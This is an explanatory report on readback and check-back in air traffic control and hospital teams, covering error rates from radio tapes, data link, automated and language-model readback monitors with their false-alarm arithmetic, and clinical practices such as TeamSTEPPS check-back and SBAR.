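A type II error is hard to catch because the controller has to compare the readback with the plan, rather than with what they remember just saying. A flight strip can help if it shows the intended altitude, but not if the controller wrote down the wrong altitude and then read it out.

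Sometimes the receiver catches the requester's mistake. On one of the 2003–04 tapes, a controller gave a climb instruction to "Alaska" 798, and the pilot replied that the flight was Air Canada 798. The controller thanked him and repeated the instruction with the right name. But Prinzo and colleagues counted 87 wrong call signs spoken by controllers, and pilots detected only nine. In 58 cases the intended crew simply answered, presumably because they could tell from context that the message was for them. A pilot is much less likely to detect a wrong altitude, because nothing about a plausible number suggests that the controller meant another.

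### How often a missed error leads to harm

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how often a hearback error leads to a runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorization. They used Kopald and Goring's analysis of incursions attributed to controllers. Uncorrected readback errors accounted for 10.7% of the incursions in a subset of six years of data. Applying that percentage to the full data set gave an estimated 129 incursions.

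To estimate the number of opportunities for harm, Chen and colleagues assumed one readback error an hour on each frequency, two frequencies at each of about 500 towers, and a hearback error rate of 40%. Their result requires every frequency to operate day and night for all six years, or about 52,600 hours:

1 × 2 × 500 × 52,600 ≈ 52.6 million readback errors

52.6 million × 0.4 ≈ 21 million hearback errors

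21 million ÷ 129 ≈ 163,000 hearback errors per incursion

They call the risk vanishingly small, but the first assumption is doubtful. One error an hour is a rounded average across all kinds of air traffic control, whereas the tower tapes contained 19 errors in 48 hours, or about 0.4 an hour. Those tapes also came from periods of moderate and heavy traffic, and towers are much quieter at night. If there were seven hearback errors in 48 hours and the other assumptions were unchanged, there would be one incursion for about every 59,000 hearback errors. If half of the hours had no errors, the figure would be about 30,000.

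The estimate can't be used to judge whether careful listening matters, because a higher hearback error rate makes each missed error look less dangerous. Raising the rate from 40% to 92% would give one incursion for every 375,000 hearback errors. The risk per error would fall by more than half, but only because the same 129 incursions would be divided among more errors.

The numerator is also uncertain. Kopald and Goring looked at incursions attributed to controllers, so their count would omit a case like Naha if investigators attributed it to the pilots. The count also covers only incursions. In the reports Cardosi and colleagues studied, the most common result of a communication error was an aircraft at the wrong altitude, which this calculation excludes.

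An average over all hearback errors combines very different risks. A missed error about the taxi route to a parking area will rarely matter much, but one about permission to enter a runway can put two aircraft on the same runway. The risk for runway instructions could therefore be much higher than the low average. The 129 incursions in six years also amount to about one every 17 days across the United States.

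### What tapes and incident reports can establish

Tape studies measure how often controllers correct errors that an analyst can hear, so they can miss cases where a pilot reads back the right frequency and then dials the wrong one. They seldom show what happened after wrong readbacks, and they do not show how many of these reflected a real misunderstanding, since a pilot may say the wrong number after setting the right one.

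Unlike tapes, incident reports describe consequences and include pilots' and controllers' own explanations, but the Volpe Center calls them a biased sample. It also cites a finding that communication problems were a factor in more than 70% of the controller errors and pilot deviations in an FAA database. That database has the same bias, so the figure does not mean that communication problems usually lead to a deviation.

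The tapes are direct evidence that readback exposes errors. In the 143 hours covered by the 1993, 1994 and 1996 studies, controllers corrected 85 wrong readbacks, or about one every hour and 40 minutes on each frequency. If those pilots had answered only "roger", the controllers would not have heard the errors. Nobody knows how many of the 85 errors would have led to a dangerous manoeuvre, because controllers might have noticed some of them later on radar. None of the studies compared flights with readback to similar flights without it, so they do not estimate how many accidents it prevents.

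## Automatic checks on readbacks

Engineers have tried to relieve busy controllers of some of the work of checking readbacks. A controller can send a clearance as text, so the crew reads it instead of having to hear it correctly. The aircraft can transmit the altitude its crew has selected, so the controller can see what they entered as well as hear what they said. Software can also transcribe the instruction and the readback, compare them and raise an alert if they differ.

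### Text messages in place of speech

With controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), the controller sends a clearance to one aircraft as a text message. The crew read it on a cockpit display and answer "WILCO", meaning they will comply, or "UNABLE".

Fast speech, accents and overlapping transmissions cannot garble a text message. Each message goes only to the aircraft the controller chose, so a crew cannot accept one meant for another flight. Pilots can reread a message instead of relying on memory, and some cockpit equipment loads a new radio frequency directly, which prevents misdialling.

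Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control Center*, studied ten hours of radio traffic recorded before the FAA introduced en route data link there. Pilots made nine readback errors in 1,169 clearances and instructions, almost the same rate as on the 1993 en route tapes. Eight of the nine were wrong radio frequencies. Frequency changes also made up half of all the clearances and instructions, and the FAA planned to send them by text from the start of data link service. Data link could therefore prevent most readback errors like these, and it would free airtime for other messages.

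Controllers can still make mistakes, such as sending the wrong clearance or sending the right one to the wrong aircraft. In earlier reports of lost radio contact at Kansas City, the controller had assigned the wrong frequency in 14% of cases and forgotten to assign one in 22%. Pilots' errors, such as misdialling, accounted for 13%.

The reply is also only an acknowledgement, so a pilot who misreads a flight level still answers WILCO. Other crews can also no longer hear what the controller is telling the aircraft around them.

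Some people in aviation worry about the silent handover, in which a controller uses data link to tell the crew simply to monitor the new frequency. If the crew tunes the wrong one, it may be some time before anyone notices. In a voice handover, the pilot calls the next controller and nearly always states the aircraft's altitude. Lennertz and colleagues note that parts of New Zealand, Australian and Canadian airspace had used silent handovers successfully for many years.

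### The altitude the crew has selected

Crews normally dial a newly assigned altitude into the autopilot's control panel. Suitably equipped aircraft transmit that number, and the controller's radar display can show it beside the aircraft's symbol.

The selected altitude is better evidence than a readback because it is the setting that will guide the aircraft. If the crew who answered "two thousand" to an assigned 12,000 feet had then selected 2,000, a display of that setting would have given the controller another chance to notice. If they had only misspoken, it would have shown 12,000, confirming that they had set the correct altitude. The display can also reveal when a pilot reads back the right altitude but dials the wrong one.

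A controller still has to look at the number unless software makes the comparison. If the controller has typed the assigned altitude into the system, the software can compare two numbers without recognizing speech. It could even catch the error when a controller types the intended altitude but says a different one.

The check covers only part of what controllers say. When a crew is told to hold short of a runway, they don't enter a setting that the aircraft could transmit. The crew of Air Carrier 1-92 could have selected 17,000 feet and still flown too high because of a wrong altimeter setting. A mismatch is also not always an error, because crews sometimes have good reason to select an altitude other than the one assigned, for example on an arrival route with several altitude limits.

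### How a readback monitor works

Software that monitors the radio can check the readback of any spoken instruction. In the design that Chen and colleagues published at MITRE in 2017, the software transcribes each transmission and uses the aircraft's call sign to pair the instruction with the reply. It then reduces both to commands and values, so that "cleared to land runway two three" becomes the command "cleared to land" with the value "runway two three". It raises an alert if the reply differs from the instruction or if the pilot reads nothing back.

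Ten retired controllers advised on the display. They liked the idea of delaying each alert to give the controller time to correct the pilot unprompted. They wanted the alert to include a sound, the call sign, and the difference between the instruction and the readback. They rejected a suggested wording for the correction because it took too much of the decision away from the controller.

Comparing readbacks with instructions automatically is difficult because most readbacks differ from the instruction in some way and are still good enough. In 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at New York's John F. Kennedy airport, controllers insisted on a correct readback only three times, over a wrong runway, a wrong taxiway and a wrong frequency. They let pilots change the order of the items, leave out the direction of a turn, answer "follow" with "behind", or even reply "see ya" to a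 frequency change. Software that flagged every difference would sound alerts almost constantly, so Chen and colleagues proposed alerts only for differences that controllers would not tolerate, that pilots do not customarily produce and that are objectively unsafe.

Transcription adds errors. After training on 127 hours of radio speech, MITRE's software got 15% of controllers' words wrong and 32% of pilots'. It did better on the content that matters, fully recognizing 96% of controllers' hold-short instructions and 88% of pilots' readbacks of them. It did worse on call signs, recognizing 79% of those spoken by controllers and 63% of those spoken by pilots. Instead of matching call signs, the software could pair each instruction with the pilot transmission that immediately followed, which came from the right pilot more than 99% of the time, but it would then miss the rare case in which the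 wrong crew accepts a clearance.

In *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), Zuluaga-Gomez, Nigmatulina and colleagues report that speech recognizers built for one airport generally work poorly at others, and that people need at least eight hours to annotate one hour of radio speech.

Real readback errors are also scarce. HAAWAII, a European project led by the German Aerospace Center, built a readback monitor with the British and Icelandic air traffic services, which recorded more than 500 hours of radio traffic, according to *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The 7.7 hours of annotated speech contained 87 readback errors, too few for training, according to slides from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's air traffic research partnership. The project therefore generated 129,000 artificial exchanges, 79,000 of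 them with errors.

### Monitors that use language models

Newer systems use language models in place of hand-written rules. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts exchanges from Chinese air traffic control into correct, incorrect, incomplete and non-standard readbacks, plus exchanges that are not readbacks. A small classifier gives each exchange a provisional label. The software then retrieves similar exchanges as worked examples, and a language model, Qwen3-14B, identifies the intent and values on each side before choosing the final label and explaining it.

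SCOPE, which combines a classifier with a language model, labelled 91% of 1,140 test exchanges correctly. The classifier alone got 87% right, and the language model without the classifier's label got 74%. Adding the language model helped most with incorrect readbacks, which may differ from the instruction by only one digit, and raised accuracy on these from 72% to 91%.

The test was easier than live radio in one respect, because the software worked from transcripts that trained controllers had typed. The researchers also created all the incorrect, incomplete and non-standard readbacks by altering correct ones, and only 48% of the test exchanges had correct readbacks. They counted unusual word order as an anomaly. For example, when a pilot answered a frequency change with the call sign, "goodbye" and the right frequency, SCOPE labelled the reply non-standard, as the researchers intended, although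 the Kennedy controllers would have let it pass.

SCOPE also proposes corrected readbacks, and it succeeded for 97% of the anomalous readbacks. It builds each correction by copying the controller's instruction and moving the call sign to the end, so the correction would repeat any mistake in the instruction.

A version with a smaller language model took 3.2 seconds per exchange, not including transcription, and was 88% accurate. Deng and colleagues consider this fast enough to warn a controller before the aircraft has fully responded.

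In *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, Chung (2026) trained a language model that takes audio as input, mostly using recordings of Czech-accented English. The model got 16.7% of words wrong. In a separate test of 56 samples, it extracted every call sign, command and value correctly in only 21. Its F1 score, which falls from 1 toward 0 as the model misses items or reports wrong ones, was 0.96 for call signs but 0.67 for both commands and values.

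Chung blames inconsistent labels for many of the model's test errors. For example, "one four knots" counted as wrong because the label was "at one four knots". This plausibly explains some of the errors, but the model had scored at least 0.98 on its training data, so it probably also struggled with unfamiliar exchanges. Chung demonstrated the readback comparison on two recordings, which are too few to give a detection rate. The system matched a correctly repeated frequency in one and found in the other that a pilot had read back flight level 110 as 130. Chung also cites a 2024 study in which people judged readbacks correctly 95.6% of the time and an automated system did so 59.9% of the time.

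An accuracy score counts a wrong altitude and a wrong frequency as equal errors. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, asked 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious different errors were, then tested whether language models could judge the danger of a faulty readback. They constructed 1,000 readbacks, 700 of them wrong, so a program that always answered "wrong" would have scored 0.70. Models without special training or detailed prompts scored between 0.71 and 0.79, and the best specially trained model scored 0.95.

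Models with similar accuracy differed widely in how often they underestimated risk. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus both judged just under 80% of readbacks correctly, but GPT-4o mini rated the risk too low in 46% of cases and Qwen-Plus in 5%. A low rate of underestimates does not prove that a model assesses risk well, since a model that called every readback extremely dangerous would never underestimate the risk.

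All three models for which Chang and colleagues give detailed results did badly on readbacks that left out a condition, such as "before ALPHA" in "climb FL250 before ALPHA", with F1 scores from 0.08 to 0.38. A pilot who reads back only "climb FL250" has the right altitude but could climb at the wrong time. The models also often mislabelled correct readbacks that contained filler words, which could cause false alarms in a control room. The models were small or already dated, so their scores do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

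### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that pilots give 10,000 readbacks and 1% are wrong. A monitor detects 95% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones. It raises 95 real alerts and 495 false ones, so only 95 of 590 alerts, or 16%, are real. In general, if a share *p* of readbacks is wrong, and the monitor flags a share *d* of wrong readbacks and a share *f* of correct ones, then

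share of alerts that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Chen and colleagues tested their software on 220 instructions to hold short of a runway. Pilots had read back 199 of these completely and 21 partly or not at all. The software flagged 19 of the 21 faulty readbacks and 18 of the 199 complete ones. About half of its alerts were therefore real, but only because nearly 10% of the readbacks counted as faulty. If 1% had been faulty, software with the same error rates would have given about ten false alerts for every real one.

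| Monitor, on 10,000 readbacks with 1% wrong | Wrong readbacks flagged | Correct readbacks flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Chen and colleagues, hold-short test | 90% | 9% | 90 | 895 | 9% |
| HAAWAII's minimum targets | 50% | 10% | 50 | 990 | 5% |

*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (2021) gives HAAWAII's targets as a detection rate above 50% and a false-alarm rate below 10%, and the last row of the table uses these limits. For the finished project, CORDIS reports 82% detection with a 67% false-alarm rate. The 67% could be the share of correct readbacks that the monitor flagged, which would make it unusable. It could also be the share of alerts that were false, in which case one alert in three was real. That is better than any row in the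 table, though the test may have contained more errors than normal traffic.

The delay that the retired controllers liked would spare controllers alerts about errors they had already corrected, but a smaller share of the remaining alerts would be real. If controllers caught 60 of the 100 wrong readbacks themselves, the illustrative monitor would flag 38 of the other 40. All 495 false alerts would remain, because they come from correct readbacks, which controllers have no reason to correct. Only 7% of alerts would then be real. At roughly 60 readbacks an hour, the rate on the 1993 en route tapes, a controller would get about three false alerts an hour.

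Whether that is acceptable depends on the instruction. A controller might well tolerate 13 false alerts to catch one missed error about entering a runway, but probably not to catch one about a taxi route to the gate. For half of its alerts to be real, a monitor that detects 95% of errors would have to flag fewer than 1 in 100 correct readbacks. The same calculation applies to any checker of rare errors, including a language model that checks another model's restatement.

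Designers can also reduce alerts by loosening the rule. Chen and colleagues calculated that 12 of the 21 hold-short alerts would disappear if the monitor accepted a readback that contained either "hold short" or the runway. But a monitor using the looser rule would have accepted the crew's reply at Naha, because it named the runway.

### Use in control rooms

None of these results comes from a readback monitor in routine operational use. Chen and colleagues carried out a feasibility study and planned a prototype. At the time, the FAA was demonstrating a simpler system at Kennedy airport that recognized a limited set of controllers' phrases and did not process pilots' replies. Deng and colleagues leave live trials to future work, and Chang and colleagues warn that none of the models they tested should be used in actual operations without further validation. An air traffic service could be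 using a monitor without having published results, so we cannot tell from the research literature whether any are in service.

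## Check-back in clinical teams

Clinical teams borrowed readback from aviation and the military but use it in different conditions. Several people often share one room, they may be treating the patient while they talk, and nobody records most of what they say. Researchers have shown that readback catches test results misheard over the telephone. They have weaker evidence that it speeds up treatment, and they have not measured how much harm it prevents.

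### Call-out, check-back and report of completion

TeamSTEPPS, a training programme that AHRQ and the US Department of Defense developed, distinguishes telling the whole team something from asking one member to do something. In a call-out, a team member announces important information to everyone at once. The American Hospital Association's *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2024) describes a nurse announcing that the patient's heart rate is 78 and the rhythm seems to be normal again. The others can then prepare for the next step. AHRQ notes that call-outs also help the record keeper, and advises speakers to address each one to a particular person by name.

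In a check-back, one person gives an order, a second repeats it, and the first confirms that the repetition is correct. In the AHA's example, Dr. Smith asks Barb, by name, to give 1 mg of epinephrine by IV push, a quick injection into a vein. Barb repeats the drug, the dose and the route, and Smith confirms that they are correct. After the injection, Barb reports that the patient has received 1 mg of epinephrine.

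The route matters as much as the dose. Doctors treat cardiac arrest with 1 mg of epinephrine by IV push, but the same injection can be dangerous if the patient's heart is beating. For a severe allergic reaction, they normally order a smaller dose injected into a muscle. Barb's repetition lets Smith check the route, but her report of completion leaves it out, so it would have sounded the same if she had injected the drug into a muscle by mistake.

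A check-back can also follow a call-out. In one of AHRQ's examples, a team member announces that the patient's blood pressure has fallen from 90/60 to 80/48, a colleague repeats both readings, and the first speaker says "Correct." Nobody has ordered anything yet, but a misheard reading could lead to the wrong treatment.

If Barb hears the order correctly but thinks the dose is too high, repeating it may not be enough to make Smith reconsider. TeamSTEPPS has a separate two-challenge rule, which says Barb should voice her concern at least twice, then turn to other colleagues or a supervisor if the danger remains. The programme also teaches SBAR, a fixed sequence for clinical messages, and teach-back, in which patients explain their care in their own words.

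### The rule for telephone orders and test results

On the telephone, the receiver follows a stricter procedure. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits US hospitals, added it to its national safety goals in the early 2000s. As the *Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory* summarizes the goal, the receiver should write down the complete order or enter it into a computer, read it back, and get confirmation from the person who gave it. Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's Read-Back Requirement* describes how the 2004 goals applied this procedure to critical test results, which may call for urgent treatment.

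The receiver reads from the written copy, as with railway train orders, so the caller can check the record that other staff will use. Some hospitals went further than the rule required. Cincinnati Children's Hospital, for example, extended the practice beyond telephone calls, according to *To Prevent Ordering Errors One Hospital Is Bringing Read Backs to the Bedside* in Today's Hospitalist.

An accurate written order can still be unsafe. The Pennsylvania bulletin describes a case in which staff took the antibiotic Zosyn from a night cabinet after the pharmacy closed and gave a patient two doses. The next day the pharmacy pointed out that Zosyn is a form of penicillin, and the staff stopped giving it, presumably because the patient had a penicillin allergy. The patient came to no harm. Reading back "Zosyn" would not have helped, because the staff had the right name but did not know the drug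 was a penicillin.

The Joint Commission's rewritten hospital manual, effective January 2026, no longer includes readback in its requirements for verbal orders or its goal on critical results. The Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) lists three requirements for verbal orders: hospitals must minimize verbal medication orders, only authorized staff may accept and record them, and the responsible practitioner must date, time and authenticate every order. The goal on critical results, in its *National Performance Goals* (2025), requires hospitals to define critical results, decide who reports them to whom, set a time limit and evaluate whether staff report on time.

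The Joint Commission may not have dropped readback. The rewrite eliminated 48% of the hospital requirements linked to federal regulations, according to the Joint Commission (2025), and some of the deleted material went into the guide its surveyors use. It also told hospitals that its expectations had not changed, so surveyors may still ask about readback. Hospitals can keep readback as their own policy.

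### Errors caught on the telephone

Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, tested the practice at three health care organizations. Laboratory staff telephoned critical results and asked each recipient to repeat the message. In 822 calls they found and corrected 29 errors, or 3.5% (95% confidence interval about 2.5% to 5%). Physicians made 6 errors in 95 calls and other recipients made 23 in 727, a difference that could be due to chance.

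Asking for the repetition and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call. The total for all 822 calls was just under three hours, or about six minutes for each error caught. A laboratory that made 50 such calls a day would spend about 11 minutes a day on it.

The error rate is about four times the rate of wrong readbacks on the 1993 en route tapes. The comparison is rough, but recipients of test results may have a harder task. Pilots can often predict what a controller will say, but someone who answers a ward telephone may not know which patient the call is about.

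The laboratory staff probably undercounted the errors, because they could record only the ones they noticed. Asking every recipient to repeat the message raised *r*, the probability of a restatement, to nearly 1, but nobody measured *n*, the probability that the caller noticed a wrong restatement.

### Speed and what the receiver remembers

Closing the loop may also save a team time in an emergency. El-Shafy and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, reviewed videos of 89 emergencies at a children's trauma centre. Two reviewers identified 387 verbal orders from team leaders and timed their completion, which took 3.85 minutes on average. Orders with a closed loop had a hazard ratio of 3.6 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.3), which means that an outstanding order was 3.6 times as likely to be completed at any given moment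 if the team had closed the loop.

El-Shafy and colleagues describe their hazard ratio of 3.6 as orders being completed 3.6 times sooner with closed-loop communication, but a hazard ratio equals a ratio of average times only if each group completes its orders at a steady rate. With steady rates, the average times would be about 1.3 minutes with closed-loop communication and 4.7 minutes without it.

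The difference is large, but check-back may not have caused all of it, because El-Shafy and colleagues observed which orders teams repeated instead of assigning teams to repeat some and not others. A nurse who isn't busy with another task can both answer and act sooner. Simple orders may also be easier to repeat and quicker to carry out. Advance warning from the ambulance crew and the level of trauma alert are unlikely to explain the result, since the study found no significant effect of either.

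Even if the reply did speed up the work, the gain may not have come from the exact repetition. Leaders had directed only 126 of the 387 orders to a particular person. When a leader calls for a drug without naming anyone, each nurse may assume that another will get it, and a reply makes clear who has taken the job. "I'll do it" could save as much time as a full readback, though it would not reveal a wrong dose. The paper's conclusion assumes that closed-loop communication prevents medical errors, but El-Shafy and colleagues measured time, not errors.

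StatPearls cites a similar finding by Siassakos and colleagues from simulated childbirth emergencies. Teams that used closed-loop communication gave magnesium sooner to a patient with eclampsia, a condition that causes seizures in pregnancy. Here too, the faster teams may have been more skilled in other ways, so closed-loop communication may not have caused the difference.

Readback may also help the receiver remember. In *Read-Back Improves Information Transfer in Simulated Clinical Crises*, Boyd, Cumin and colleagues (2014) ran 88 simulations in which nurses and anaesthetic assistants knew facts about a patient that the arriving anaesthetist did not. They noted from video each time someone mentioned one of these facts and how the anaesthetist responded. Anaesthetists who read a fact back were about eight times as likely to know it as those who gave no verbal response.

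Saying a fact aloud could itself help people remember it, so this benefit would occur even if nobody noticed an error. However, the anaesthetists chose what to repeat, so they may have read back the facts they already understood or thought important. They would probably have remembered many of those anyway.

### How often teams close the loop

In *Closed-Loop Communication in Interprofessional Emergency Teams*, Gjøvikli and Valeberg (2023) observed 60 teams, including 120 anaesthesia staff, during real emergencies. Only 45% of call-outs led to a closed loop. If recipients in the laboratory study had repeated 45% of the messages, and errors had been equally common in repeated and unrepeated messages, the callers would have caught about 13 errors instead of 29.

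Other researchers report figures from a few per cent to about three quarters. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, Ryan, Williams and colleagues (2025) observed orders at an adult trauma centre in Milwaukee. In *The Use of Specific Coordination Behaviours to Manage Information Processing*, Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024) compared trauma teams in real emergencies and in simulations.

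| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with a closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| El-Shafy and colleagues | Leaders' orders, children's trauma centre | 26% |
| Gjøvikli and Valeberg | Call-outs, real emergencies | 45% |
| Ryan and colleagues | Drug orders, adult trauma centre | 74% |
| Ryan and colleagues | Blood orders, adult trauma centre | 62% |
| Fornander and colleagues | Team members' utterances, real emergencies | 3.6% |
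| Fornander and colleagues | Team members' utterances, simulations | 7.7% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Many utterances in a trauma room, such as remarks to the patient, do not need to be repeated, so closed loops will always be a small share of all utterances. Ryan and colleagues counted any audible repetition of an order as a closed loop, even if the leader did not confirm it, so a team could score well by their method and poorly by one that required confirmation.

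The two figures from Fornander and colleagues are directly comparable, and teams closed the loop about twice as often in simulations as in real emergencies. Fornander and colleagues suspect that people behaved differently because they knew someone was watching. Rates from simulations may therefore overstate how often teams close the loop in ordinary work.

Experience and leadership also seem to matter. StatPearls cites a 2013 study by Härgestam and colleagues of trauma teams in training, in which people who had taken at least two simulated trauma courses closed the loop more often than people who had taken none. Teams with authoritarian leaders did so less often. People who choose extra courses may already communicate more carefully, so the study does not prove that the courses worked.

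### Orders too incomplete to check

Ryan and colleagues also checked whether each drug order gave the name, dose and route, and only 23 of 163 gave all three. Leaders left out the route most often, perhaps because they expected everyone to assume the drug would be given intravenously. The name and dose were both present in 58% of the orders. For 100 orders, the observer also recorded whether the leader stated the unit of the dose, and only four included it.

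None of the 21 blood orders was complete. In 11 of them, the leader named neither the product (whole blood or packed red cells) nor the blood type, as in "Hang a unit of blood." A nurse can repeat that order correctly and still fetch the wrong blood. The hospital had begun the study after a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood following an incomplete order. This mismatch can lead to serious harm in a later pregnancy.

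Teams repeated 13 of the 21 blood orders, so they often closed the loop on an order that did not specify which blood to give. The nurse can prevent this by asking which type the leader wants or by adding the missing detail when repeating the order, for example "One unit of O-negative packed cells?" The leader then hears the nurse's assumption and can correct it.

These repetitions also came from memory. Physicians at this hospital entered orders into the electronic record only after examining the patient, so, unlike with telephone orders, nurses had no written order to read from.

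### Training with a blindfold

Some instructors teach closed-loop communication by blindfolding the team leader during a simulated emergency. A leader who cannot see whether a nurse has started an infusion has to ask or wait for a report. Scicchitano, Stark and colleagues used the method with new doctors on an advanced life support course (*Blindfolding Improves Communication in Inexperienced Residents Undergoing ACLS Training*).

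StatPearls attributes the expected benefit of blindfolding team leaders partly to changes in the brain, citing research in which blind adults processed sound and touch in the visual cortex. Those findings are weak evidence about a sighted doctor in a short exercise. The simpler explanation is that blindfolded leaders must rely on what people tell them.

In a master's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Closed-Loop Communication Training for Healthcare Providers*, Aas (2024) systematically reviewed randomized trials of such training and found only four eligible trials among 1,493 search results, with 197 participants in total. All four compared simulations with and without a blindfold. In most, the blindfolded groups closed the loop more often, but one showed no significant difference. In two, the blindfolded groups made significantly fewer communication errors. The trials showed no significant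 improvement in task performance, apart from some sign of better non-clinical skills among team leaders.

Three of the four trials had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and Aas rated the evidence on how often teams closed the loop as very uncertain. The fall in communication errors is also hard to interpret. If the people scoring a simulation count an unanswered order as a communication error, a team can lower its count by answering more often, even if nobody would have misunderstood the order. Both groups practised in simulations, so the trials tested the effect of the blindfold, not whether hospitals that require check-back are safer than those that don't.

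### From caught errors to patient safety

People who recommend check-back often cite how many patient safety incidents involve poor communication. *Impacts of Communication Type and Quality on Patient Safety Incidents* (Keshtkar, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies published from 2013 to 2023. In 42 of them, researchers had looked at communication as one possible cause among several, and poor communication contributed to a median of 24% of incidents (interquartile range 12% to 47%). In the other four, poor communication was the only identified cause of a median of 13% of incidents.

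These figures are uncertain. Keshtkar and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low or very low, and 32 of the 46 studies relied on voluntary incident reports. Among the studies of contributing causes, the median was 48% for those with a high risk of bias and 22% for those with a low risk. Keshtkar and colleagues also cite a Joint Commission figure of more than 60% for adverse events in US hospitals, which is well above their own median.

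None of the 46 studies compared better with worse communication, so they cannot show how many incidents an improvement would prevent. The review also counts far more than misheard orders as poor communication, including missing notes, late messages, failures at shift changes and misunderstandings between staff and patients.

Suppose, for illustration, that communication contributes to 24% of incidents, a quarter of those involve a misheard order or result, and check-back catches half of the misheard messages. Check-back could then prevent at most 0.24 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 3% of incidents. The figure would be lower if other causes would have harmed some of the patients anyway.

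Differences between teams also make it hard to show that closed-loop communication causes better performance. *Team Leader Communication in Ad Hoc Teams*, a systematic review, includes a 2015 simulation study by Briggs and colleagues of leaders' skills and their teams' non-technical skills, such as communication and decision making. The team's score correlated with the leader's score for communication and teamwork (0.60), but more strongly with the leader's score for decision making (0.79). A team that closes its loops may therefore do well partly because its leader makes good decisions.

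The laboratory study avoids much of this problem because the callers corrected specific errors. But correcting a misheard value does not always prevent harm, because the recipient might have looked up the result on a computer before acting, or the wrong value might have led to the same treatment. If one misheard result in 100 would have harmed a patient, the 29 corrections would have prevented about 0.3 cases of harm. To detect an effect that small, researchers would need to compare many thousands of calls with and without readback, or measure a more common outcome such as wrong treatment.

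### Time, noise and repetition

The usual objection to check-back is that it takes time and adds to the noise. StatPearls warns that if every team member started call-outs and check-backs, the overload could delay assessment and treatment. The AHA's guide, by contrast, recommends closed-loop communication in every clinical and non-clinical setting.

Repeating orders probably takes little time. Leaders of the children's trauma teams gave an average of about four verbal orders per emergency. If each repetition and confirmation took five seconds, they would add just over 20 seconds of talk per emergency, while an average order took nearly four minutes to complete.

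Noise is a more serious problem because only one person can be understood at a time. But repetition can also help people who missed the original order. In Milwaukee, the observer, within five feet of the team leader, could not make out 22% of drug orders. For some of these, the observer heard only the repetition, which suggests that colleagues farther away may have depended on it too.

Teams can limit the noise by having one named receiver repeat each order and by requiring full repetition only for details that could cause harm if misheard, such as a drug, dose, route or blood type. An acknowledgement is enough for a request to move a lamp. International aviation rules similarly allow pilots to acknowledge less critical messages without repeating them.

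## SBAR and structured handoffs

A check-back begins with an order, but a nurse often has to telephone a doctor first, describe a patient the doctor cannot see, and get the doctor to act. SBAR puts such a message in a fixed sequence: situation, background, assessment, recommendation. It does not require the doctor to repeat any of it. I-PASS, a later scheme for handing patients over between shifts, adds a closing summary by the person taking over.

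### A nurse's call to a doctor

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *SBAR Tool* (2017) includes a sample call from a nurse, Sharon Smith, to a Dr. Jones.

| Part | Question | What Smith tells Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | What is happening? | Mr. Holloway, 55, in room 217, is pale, sweaty, confused and weak, and complains of chest pressure |
| Background | What led up to it? | He has a history of high blood pressure, came in with bleeding in the gut and received two units of blood. Two hours ago, red cells made up 31% of his blood, which is low. His blood pressure is 90/50 and his pulse is 120 |
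| Assessment | What does the caller think is wrong? | He is probably still bleeding, and without more blood tests she cannot rule out a heart attack |
| Recommendation | What does the caller want? | A heart tracing, blood tests, and Jones at the bedside right away |

Before calling, the nurse should examine the patient, read the latest notes and have the chart at hand. This preparation can correct her own mistakes, which an accurate readback would only repeat.

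Suppose Jones answers, "OK, get the tracing and call me with the results." Smith has delivered all four parts of SBAR, but she can't tell whether Jones missed the blood pressure or heard it and decided that the visit could wait. The fixed order also prompted her to make a request, but she asked for "labs" without naming the tests.

In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's procedure, the nurse finishes by recording how the patient's condition changed and that she notified the physician. That record shows that she passed on the message but doesn't show whether Jones understood it. To close the loop, Jones would have to restate it, for example, "Holloway, 90 over 50, possibly bleeding again, and you want me there now", and Smith would have to confirm it.

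In this call Smith, the nurse, makes the request, although Jones, the doctor, outranks her. Once Jones starts giving orders, the roles reverse, and Smith should read the orders back. A single call may therefore need a closed loop in each direction, and SBAR does not include either one.

### From a submarine to the delivery ward

As a US Navy officer on a nuclear submarine, Doug Bonacum had to brief the captain after his night shift about dangers that might arise. He gave the situation, the background, his assessment and his recommendation. He later worked on patient safety at Kaiser Permanente, a large non-profit US health system, where he, Suzanne Graham and the physician Michael Leonard adapted the format for hospitals. Relias Media's *SBAR checklist can cut risk at patient handoff* traces their work to a 1999 Institute of Medicine report on medical errors, which identified handoffs as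 particularly risky.

In *The human factor* (2004), Leonard, Graham and Bonacum address the problem that nurses learn to describe a patient broadly while doctors learn to go straight to the main point. Many nurses also recall being taught that they don't make diagnoses. A nurse may therefore describe the symptoms at length while an impatient doctor waits to find out what the nurse wants.

Rank makes this worse. Leonard and colleagues describe a labour that everyone considers low-risk until a problem develops. The nurse expects an unpleasant reply from the doctor, so she first tries to fix the problem herself. When she finally asks for help, the doctor tells her to try three things and call back in an hour. Leonard and colleagues call indirect requests the "hint and hope" model. SBAR requires the nurse to state a judgement and a request rather than only hint at them.

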